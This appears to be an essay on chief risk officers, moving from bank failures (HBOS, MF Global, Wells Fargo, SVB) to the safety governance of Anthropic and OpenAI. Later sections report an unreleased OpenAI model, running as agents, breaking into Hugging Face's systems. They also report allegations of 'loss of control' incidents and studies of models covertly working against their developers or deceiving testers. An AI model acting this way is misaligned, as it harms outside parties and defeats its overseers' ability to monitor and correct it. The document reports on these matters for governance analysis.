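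In November 2004 Moore learned that he was losing his job. The chief executive, James Crosby, wrote that the decision was his alone.

The bank attributed Moore's departure to a reorganisation. In *Sir James Crosby's full statement*, Crosby (2009) said he had raised the risk function so that it reported directly to the chief executive, and had asked Moore to leave as part of the change. The Herald reported that he later told a parliamentary commission the bank had not removed Moore for challenging it.

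KPMG investigated Moore's complaint for the bank and supported the bank's account. It interviewed 28 people over about 80 hours and concluded that Moore had lost his job largely because of poor relationships with senior colleagues. It found no evidence that he had lost it for doing it too well. The Financial Services Authority (2009) still defended that outcome four years later.

KPMG was a problematic choice of investigator because it was both the bank's own auditor and Moore's former firm. The FCA and PRA, the two regulators that had replaced the FSA, called the appointment inappropriate "even by the standards of the time" in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official report on the collapse. They also noted that Moore had not objected at the outset, and thought the investigation was comprehensive. Crosby had complained to KPMG that it interviewed far too many people for far too long.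 Moore says it still missed key witnesses.

Moore's claims about sales had fairly good support. The FSA had itself written that controls at the Halifax had not kept pace with an increasingly sales-driven business. It is harder to determine why he lost his job, because the two explanations overlap. A man whose job is to object to his colleagues' plans will probably have poor relationships with some of them, whether or not he is tactless. HBOS settled his legal claim in 2005 for what he calls substantial damages, but employers also settle claims they expect to win.

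Moore's replacement, Jo Dawson, had a better reporting line than he did. As the first group risk director, she reported to the chief executive, sat on the executive committee and later joined the board. But her background was in sales, and she had no veto. She described the role as one of influence rather than authority. Crosby told the FSA that she had to succeed in the post to use it as a "launch pad" for a more senior one. This gave her a reason to satisfy the regulator, but also to stay on good terms with the executives who would decide on her promotion. She moved on after about a year. Two more directors without a background in risk followed, making three in three years.

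Most of the losses that sank HBOS came from divisions Moore had not complained about. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent by themselves (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, 2013). Moore's dispute was with the retail division, and he had told the FSA that his relations with the others were good.

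At HBOS, nobody outside the corporate division properly checked its loans. The central risk department looked at a sample after approval to see whether the lenders had followed the process. Internal audit did not assess credit decisions because it believed the risk department or the business had the expertise. The FCA and PRA called this a fundamental gap. In July 2008 the risk department told the board that the bank's ability to manage credit risk lagged behind the industry, and the bank failed three months later.

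### MF Global

At the American broker MF Global, the chief risk officer reported directly to the chief executive, who was also the main source of the risk. The firm had created the post on the advice of consultants it hired after an earlier trading incident. Michael Roseman told a congressional subcommittee that he held the post from August 2008 to January 2011 (*Statement of Michael K. Roseman*, 2012).

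The chief executive, Jon Corzine, was buying large amounts of European government debt. The firm used the bonds as collateral for loans that lasted until the bonds matured, and kept the difference if the bonds paid more interest than the loans cost. The main danger was running out of cash, because if the bonds fell in price, the firm could have to put up more collateral long before any government defaulted. The bet eventually reached $6.3 billion, so a demand for another 5% in collateral would have taken $315 million.

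Roseman, MF Global's risk officer, expressed concern in October 2010, when the positions were approaching $3.5 billion to $4 billion (Associated Press, 2012). Corzine and others challenged the scenarios he presented (CNNMoney, 2012). MF Global replaced him in January 2011, and he later testified that his views on risk "certainly played a factor" (Fox Business, *Ex-MF Global Risk Officer Says Ousted After Warnings*).

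His successor, Michael Stockman, had the same title but a narrower job. He could still measure the risk of the bonds, but according to press reports from late 2011, the firm did not allow him to say how the trades might affect it as a whole, including whether they could undermine investors' confidence. That question mattered most because a broker that borrows as heavily as MF Global did can fail if investors lose confidence in it.

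The U.S. House of Representatives (2012) took evidence from Roseman and Stockman on 2 February 2012. Stockman denied having been hired as a yes man, according to *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges*. Roseman had an interest in showing that he had been right, and the link between his warning and his removal rests mainly on his own account. The timing and Stockman's smaller remit make that account more believable. MF Global went bankrupt at the end of October 2011, about a year after Roseman's warning.

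### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, the risk staff of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, reported to the division's managers, who were also responsible for its sales. Employees opened accounts that customers had not authorised.

A risk officer in that position can easily report the problem in a way that makes it look small. Suppose a bank's sales division has 50,000 staff and dismisses 500 of them in a year for inventing accounts. The division can truthfully say that it dismissed only 1% of its staff and that it deals with offenders firmly. Somebody from outside the division would be more likely to ask how many offenders it had missed. If its checks catch one in ten, 5,000 people are inventing accounts, and the sales targets are a more likely cause than individual dishonesty. But a risk officer who blames the targets is asking her own superior to give up revenue.

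In February 2017 the board dismissed four current or former managers of the division for cause, including its former chief risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Wells Fargo fires four executives during investigation* (2017). The four lost their 2016 bonuses, unvested shares and outstanding options. The board evidently did not think the reporting line excused her.

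Four directors and an outside law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (April 2017). The effort was serious, but the directors were investigating managers whom the board had supervised, so they had some incentive to conclude that managers had withheld information from them. *Wells Fargo Unauthorized Account Openings* (Smith and Reiners, 2017), a case study for bank directors, also draws on the banking regulator's review of its own supervision. It describes mistakes made over many years, so the directors had plenty of time to ask questions.

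### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no working chief risk officer for much of 2022. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to a company filing cited by Insurance Journal (2023). Olson worked in New York, across the country from most of the other senior managers. The bank failed in March 2023.

The main American interest rate rose by about four percentage points between the end of April and the end of December, while the post was empty. Rising rates reduce the value of bonds a bank already owns. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, bought for $100, is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. A bank can wait for the bond to mature and get its $100 back, unless its depositors want their money sooner. SVB relied heavily on deposits too large for government insurance to cover in full, and customers with such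 deposits have good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

The Federal Reserve (2023) called SVB's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". It blamed senior managers for failing to manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk, the directors for failing to hold them to account, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. Any finance chief or treasurer should know what rising rates do to bonds, so the bank did not need a CRO to see the danger. A CRO might have insisted that somebody act on it, although SVB bought many of its long-dated bonds while it still had a CRO. The vacancy may have contributed to the failure, and it may also reflect how little the bank's leaders cared about the job.

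### Is the post a façade?

A more cynical reading of these cases is that the risk officer's real job is to reassure outsiders. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory behind this view by studying how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, policies and grievance procedures, and over time judges came to accept these as evidence that an employer was obeying the law. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law is meant to restrain help decide what it requires.

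Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that the same thing has happened to privacy. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and concluded that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" had replaced real protection. For example, a product team might finish designing an app that records users' locations and only then fill in a privacy assessment, which the privacy officer signs without any change to the data the app collects.

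Waldman's *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. A review in Jotwell describes the book's privacy professionals as well-meaning and well trained, but says their companies limit their influence and turn their work towards collecting more data. Replacing them with more principled people would therefore not necessarily help.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion about a decade earlier, after interviewing leading privacy officers at American companies. They found that privacy professionals had helped move their firms beyond notices and consent forms to asking whether a use of data would violate customers' expectations. Pressure from outside helped these officers, as the FTC had become an active privacy regulator, campaigners had grown more influential, and the press and the market punished companies for scandals.

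The two accounts disagree about what a vague law does. In Edelman's theory, vagueness lets a firm define compliance as whatever it already does. In the other, vagueness can help an officer who is backed by an active regulator, because nobody in the firm can be sure that a completed form is enough. The outcome probably depends on whether the regulator checks the form or what the firm does with the data.

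Neither set of interviews shows how common each outcome is. Bamberger and Mulligan talked to leaders in the field, who are the most likely to have influence. Waldman also talked to engineers, who are better placed to know whether a privacy review changed a product, but his interviews don't show what share of reviews did. Waldman's interviewer on TeachPrivacy accepts that privacy programmes have significant shortcomings but still considers many of them a good thing. TeachPrivacy sells privacy training, so the interviewer has an interest in such programmes, though his position seems reasonable.

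The HBOS case supports part of the façade argument. In 2004 the accounting firm PwC reviewed the bank's risk management for the FSA, interviewed 63 people and found that the systems were generally working well. PwC warned that the bank's structure could work only if the central risk functions had "teeth". In December 2004, the month Moore left, the FSA removed an extra capital requirement it had placed on the bank, partly because of this review. PwC's assessment may have been fair at the time, but by the end of 2005 the three most senior and qualified people in risk, who had made the framework work, had all left. The framework stayed much the same on paper, and the FSA went on relying on the assessment.

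In September 2005 the FSA suggested a better test when it told Dawson that a key question was whether her department could get the divisions "to stop doing things". A board could apply that test to any risk officer by asking for the last three decisions the officer changed.

### What a better reporting line could have changed

A direct line to the chair of the audit committee would have helped Moore with the missing minute and the missing report. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports his view that executives responsible for growth may not act on warnings that would hinder it. But access to the directors might not have saved his job, even with a formal vote on his removal. KPMG told the FSA that the non-executives were outspoken in criticising him, although the audit committee's chair had praised his work that same November. The directors would also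 have struggled to judge a warning about corporate loans, because only one of the audit committee's six members between 2005 and 2008 had operational banking experience, and he arrived in 2007.

Roseman needed to report to someone besides Corzine. A committee of independent directors could have questioned him privately about his scenarios and demanded an explanation before anyone replaced him. The directors might still have preferred Corzine's judgement, since he had once run Goldman Sachs and the bonds would have seemed to prove him right for most of the following year. A second reporting line also would not have helped anyone find customers' money, about $1.2 billion of which disappeared from their accounts.

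Wells Fargo had the most to gain from having the division's risk staff report to a central chief risk officer (CRO). If the CRO had appraised them and set their pay, they could have blamed the sales targets without accusing their own superior. But the central risk department would still have needed the division's records on complaints and dismissals, and only the bank's leaders could have lowered the targets.

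Even a perfect reporting line would not have helped SVB's directors while the post of chief risk officer (CRO) was vacant. The board could have named an acting CRO in April and asked every month how the search was going. Failing that, it could have asked the finance chief directly about rising interest rates.

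## Which risk roles do AI developers have?

Most frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not describe a chief risk officer's post in their published safety policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal audit.

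With twelve companies, the median is the average of the sixth and seventh scores. Assuming no score can be negative, a median of 0% means that at least seven companies scored 0% on this item.

Developers usually call these policies safety frameworks. In its framework, a company explains how it looks for severe risks, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the time of the study.

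Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion and combined these into a weighted overall score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on board oversight and 0% on audit, and another scores 0% and 60%. With equal weights they average 40% and 30%, but the ceiling is 70%. For the governance criteria, which cover decision-making, audit and board oversight, the actual ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, the widest gap in the study. For risk analysis the ceiling was only 28%. A developer could therefore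 improve its governance a lot by copying its competitors, but none of them has documented a good way to analyse the risks.

The scores measure what companies have written down. A developer with an excellent head of risk would score zero if its framework did not mention the post, and a developer could score well even if it ignored its risk officer's every warning. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Siméon Campos is also one of the scorers, so a company that manages risk sensibly in some other way might get less credit than it deserves.

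According to the study, most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. A risk officer at such a company could therefore not cite any wording that requires anyone to stop.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has come closest to creating a risk officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, makes a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for carrying it out. The policy is voluntary, and it covers only catastrophic risks. The RSO has six listed duties:

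- proposing changes to the policy when needed;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports that somebody may have broken the policy;
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy.

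The second duty gives the RSO more power than most risk officers have, since a bank's CRO can usually only challenge decisions. The duty to check contracts could also matter a great deal, because a deal with a large customer can commit a company to a release date. An RSO who reads the draft can object before anyone signs it.

Anthropic does not state in the policy whom the RSO reports to, who sets the RSO's pay or who can remove the RSO. It describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", so the officer could also hold another job in the company, an arrangement known as "dual hatting" that the Basel Committee advises banks against. Unless some other company rule prevents it, the chief executive could replace an RSO who refused an approval without a vote by the directors.

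#### Who approves a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses how dangerous its models are, describes its precautions and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then review and approve it, deciding whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models.

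After deciding, the chief executive and the RSO send the report, their decisions and the colleagues' criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. Passing on the criticisms is a good rule because it lets the directors see which objections the two approvers heard and did not accept.

Anthropic's policy appears to require both the chief executive and the RSO to approve a Risk Report, so the RSO could block one by withholding approval. But Anthropic does not explain in the policy what happens if the two disagree. At NASA, a dispute between a project and a technical authority goes up the hierarchy, if necessary to the Administrator. Anthropic's policy neither explicitly gives the RSO the right to take such a disagreement to the directors nor forbids it.

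The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves in one case, when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Suppose a new model would give a competent terrorist real help, but a rival already sells a model that gives the same help. The absolute risk is high, but the new model adds little to it. Every developer can make this argument about the others, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the whole industry. It is therefore sensible not to leave the decision to the chief executive and the RSO, who run the process. However, Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the analysis played a "major" role. If the chief executive and the RSO do, they also decide whether they need approval from the board and the Trust.

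According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, from April, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also required the company to brief the Trust regularly. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic cannot legally share.

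Unless the Trust requests it, outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The second condition is easy to meet, because only one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust needs to judge the redactions significant. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days, so the directors may finish with the report before the reviewers do. Anthropic says it will try to have the review completed first.

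#### Complaints, including complaints about the RSO

Employees can report possible breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record of the report and the findings, and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

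If a complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one of its recipients must be a board member. This addresses a weakness that the McDonald's case exposed, where some staff were afraid to complain to the human resources department because David Fairhurst ran it. The policy has no similar route for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the main decisions with the RSO.

The quarterly update also covers unconfirmed reports, which makes it harder for a manager to keep a complaint from the directors by never finishing the investigation. A complaint can still take up to three months to reach them, and the company decides what counts as "material".

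Two other arrangements make it harder for the chief executive and the RSO to keep a problem to themselves. First, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report. Until July, every employee with regular clearance had the right to see it, but Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. Second, about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The firm checks only procedure, so it could confirm that the RSO approved every report on time without noticing that one of the approvals was a mistake.

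In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of model tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged that these failings had posed no more than minimal risk. Someone at the company was evidently checking its conduct against the policy, although a three-day delay is easier to admit than a release that should not have happened.

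Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, starting with a comprehensive rewrite. Versions before that committed the company to specific safeguards whatever its competitors did. The current one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to do by itself. For future models, Anthropic has also replaced lists of required controls, which it found too rigid, with a requirement for strong arguments that a model is safe. An RSO who could once have refused approval because a listed control was missing now has to argue that the case for safety is not strong enough. The RSO does have a part in changing this standard, because the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

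### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI relies on a committee of advisers instead of a single risk officer. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

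Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding security holes. The decision then goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model, first with automated tests and then, if needed, with deeper ones that may involve human experts. They report on what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of people whom the company's leadership appoints, assesses whether the model has reached a threshold.
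3. If the model is High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. Staff report on how well the safeguards work.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any risk that remains.
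6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group can advise and have its reasoning recorded, but it cannot block a decision. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Members serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who wants another term therefore depends on the approval of the people whose plans the group assesses, much like a risk officer whose superior writes their appraisal.

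The directors can reverse a decision only if they know about it. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, but its listed decision-making practices do not require anyone to tell the committee when the chief executive has overruled the group. Adding that requirement would take little extra work, since OpenAI already records the group's decisions and reasons.

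Some press accounts give the committee a larger role. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models. Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive makes the final decision and the board may reverse it. The two descriptions are equivalent only if the committee reviews every release beforehand. If it reviews them afterwards, reversing a decision means withdrawing a product that customers already use, which directors will be much more reluctant to do.

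OpenAI also treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's rule, but they do not require a vote by the directors.

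OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws on AI. OpenAI (2026) still calls the earlier framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The people who may propose changes to the newer framework include the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the CISO, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The list does not include a chief risk officer or a head of internal audit. The legal department runs the process and determines which changes the framework needs, so it has more control over this document than the chief compliance officer does.

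### Safety and research under one executive

In July 2026 OpenAI changed the reporting line of its safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relayed a Wired report. Saachi Jain became interim head, and the safety teams were to report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety.

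Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the change in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He wanted safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" and to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This is the usual argument for putting a security chief under the technology chief, and it has some merit, since safety staff who work alongside researchers hear of changes early.

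An executive responsible for both research and safety has to settle disputes between the two alone, and the people above may never learn about them. This drawback is also known from older industries. NASA's Marshall centre, for example, had a similar reporting line before the Challenger accident. OpenAI's arrangement could work better if Glaese takes the safety side's objections upward. Anyone judging it would need to know how her performance is assessed, especially whether a delayed launch counts against her.

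Engadget reported that OpenAI kept the separate post of head of preparedness after the July changes. The company had advertised the job in December 2025 and filled it in early 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) said the holder leads the technical strategy for the Preparedness Framework and carries it out.

What happened to the staff is less certain. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The disagreement could partly be about what counts as disbanding, since a company can move most of a team's members into other departments and keep a team of the same name. Knowing how many people reported to the head of preparedness before and after July would settle most of it. A head of preparedness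 with few staff would have the same problem as the CRO whose analysts cannot keep up with the number of loans.

### Paul Christiano joins the board

Board oversight at OpenAI became stronger in September, when Paul Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is a researcher who helped develop one of the main methods of training language models from human feedback. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor, chairs the committee.

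Christiano can follow technical arguments that many directors could not, and he is unlikely to accept a reassuring summary without asking how the staff know it is true. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

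His observer's seat on the commercial company's board may prove as useful as his vote on the committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The company's directors discuss products and money, so a committee member who sits in on both boards can notice when a launch date that one has heard about depends on a safety question that the other is still considering. But he is only one member of the committee. He also worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and may share some assumptions with the people he supervises, though his public pessimism suggests that he does not share all of them.

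### From releases to training

OpenAI was already changing its safety rules when Christiano arrived. In its April 2025 framework, the company said it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before reaching that level. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By then OpenAI had determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might already have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it may have reached that level before updating the framework.

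The old framework was also likely to miss problems with unreleased models, because its reviews happened mainly before a launch. It required the Safety Advisory Group to review each covered deployment, with extra precautions during development for Critical models. Much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026 involved models that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI has since moved the checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's long-term aim is a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. It described these as early guidelines and was still working on a framework to formalize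 them.

By November OpenAI required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before the public could. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives some evidence that such reviews have consequences. It reports that OpenAI had paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Someone at OpenAI can evidently stop a model, but the announcement does not credit a particular officer or committee, so it does not show whether the advisers could have done so against the chief executive's wishes.

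OpenAI is rather vague about who checks these reviews. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. If "may" means the group sees only some of the decisions, whoever chooses them has considerable power. A formal rule could remove the doubt by listing which decisions must go to the group, such as every move from research to internal use.

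### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The model was running as many agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage that month.

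OpenAI thus took a week from the end of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and the victim had gone public four days before OpenAI made the connection. A tight deadline for telling the directors could not have shortened that week, because the deadline would have started only on 20 July. Better monitoring of the agents could have shortened it and might have prevented part of the damage. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion, because by November it was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools and had cut training off from the live internet.

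The breach is weak evidence about the July reorganisation. The press reported Heidecke's departure on about 12 July, during the attack, so staff presumably set up the tests and monitoring under the old reporting lines.

OpenAI summarises its plan for AI safety incidents in the Frontier Governance Framework. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's policy is the procedure for reports of noncompliance. The table compares the two on the five parts of a complete escalation duty.

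| | Anthropic: breaches of its safety policy | OpenAI: AI safety incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of possible noncompliance; a higher trigger if the company confirms it and it involves a material safety risk | An event that staff assess as an AI safety incident |
| Recipient | The board | "Appropriate internal teams", and outside authorities where the law requires it |
| Deadline | Quarterly, or "promptly" for the higher trigger | The legal deadline for outside reports; the summary gives none for internal ones |
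| Record | The report and the findings | A retrospective "if needed" |
| Next step | The company corrects a confirmed breach and may tell the public | Response teams investigate and contain the incident; the company then deals with the root causes and considers whether to tell outsiders |

Neither document includes a further step for an employee whose report gets no response. Anthropic's duty is more complete, but it covers only breaches of its policy, so it would not apply if an agent escaped from a test even though everybody had followed the policy. OpenAI's plan has a better trigger, the incident itself, and allows for reports from many sources, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. The public summary does not include a rule on when the Safety and Security Committee hears about an incident. The full plan may well include one, and OpenAI has good reasons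 to keep some of the plan confidential, but publishing a rule on when to tell the directors would reveal nothing to an attacker.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face breach prompted a series of similar admissions, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations. If the number is even roughly right, someone had to decide which incidents to report to the directors. A company without a clear threshold leaves that choice to the managers who run the tests.

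### What the rules ask of internal roles

California and the European Union have tied the companies' frameworks to the law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal use of models as well as their products. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

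OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian act and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes. A regulator therefore knows which company to contact. The British regime for banks is quite different because it holds named managers responsible.

The Irish board gives a second group of directors a reason to ask about the same models. OpenAI presents material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to both the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors. But the framework does not specify whether the Irish directors could keep a model off the European market after the chief executive had approved it. If they cannot, their oversight depends on how much the American company chooses to tell them.

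Under the Californian act, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines make existing promises more credible but may also discourage companies from making precise ones, unless the law lists what the promises must contain. For example, a company that promises its safety chief will inform the board of serious incidents within 24 hours may be fined if someone is late. If it promises only that the safety chief will inform the board "as appropriate", it is hard to show that it broke its promise.

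Companies can also keep the detailed roles out of the legally binding document. Anthropic writes that separate documents will address legal requirements that go beyond or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The RSO's six duties therefore appear in a voluntary policy, and a regulator might find it hard to fine Anthropic if the RSO neglected one of them. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian act, but that document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about deployments. Lawyers could dispute whether this reference makes the Safety Advisory Group's procedures part of OpenAI's commitments under the act.

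The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, comes closer to specifying internal roles. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Banks already have roughly the same arrangements above and outside the CRO. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

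It has already had some effect. In November OpenAI named four outside organisations that would get what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems, and linked this to its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. They have different jobs:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
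- METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults.

The first three do work that resembles an audit. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. An internal auditor who had helped to fix a system would have to let somebody else check it afterwards. The four can see the models, code, training data and monitoring systems they need for each assessment, which is more than most outside directors see. They have been asked to examine the models and the safeguards, so their assessments could find a fault in a model without revealing that an employee had reported it months earlier and been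 overruled.

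## Does the risk-officer model suit AI developers?

Too few AI developers have had a chief risk officer (CRO) to measure whether the post makes a developer safer. The case for one rests on experience in other industries and on the argument that the people who train a model have an incentive to think well of it, so someone else should tell the directors how dangerous it is.

### The case for a separate officer

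Schuett describes how the three lines of defense could work at an AI company. Researchers who lead projects would manage their projects' risks, under the chief scientist or chief technology officer. The chief risk officer would support and challenge these researchers, and would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Schuett expects this arrangement to close gaps in risk coverage. Suppose one team tests whether a new model can write malicious code, and another team later connects the model to the internet. Each may assume that the other has tested what the connected model can do. A chief risk officer who keeps a list of every risk and the team managing it would notice that nobody had. Schuett admits that his argument is theoretical, and that evidence from other industries may not apply to companies that do as much research as AI developers.

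The CRO's reports also need checking. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that the CRO tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust the CRO's figures. He gives four reasons why a developer's tests of its own models may mislead:

- the developer may not test for a dangerous capability at all;
- a model may behave differently in real use than in the laboratory;
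- the people who run the tests often build the model too, and want to release it;
- a model may become able to deceive its testers.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) separates the jobs more sharply. A risk owner is a senior manager who decides what to do about a particular risk and answers for it. The board oversees those decisions, and auditors test whether the arrangement works. The CRO runs the process but owns none of the risks. The paper warns that without a CRO, managers are likely to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety.

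Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions together with the chief executive, does not fit this scheme.

#### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023.

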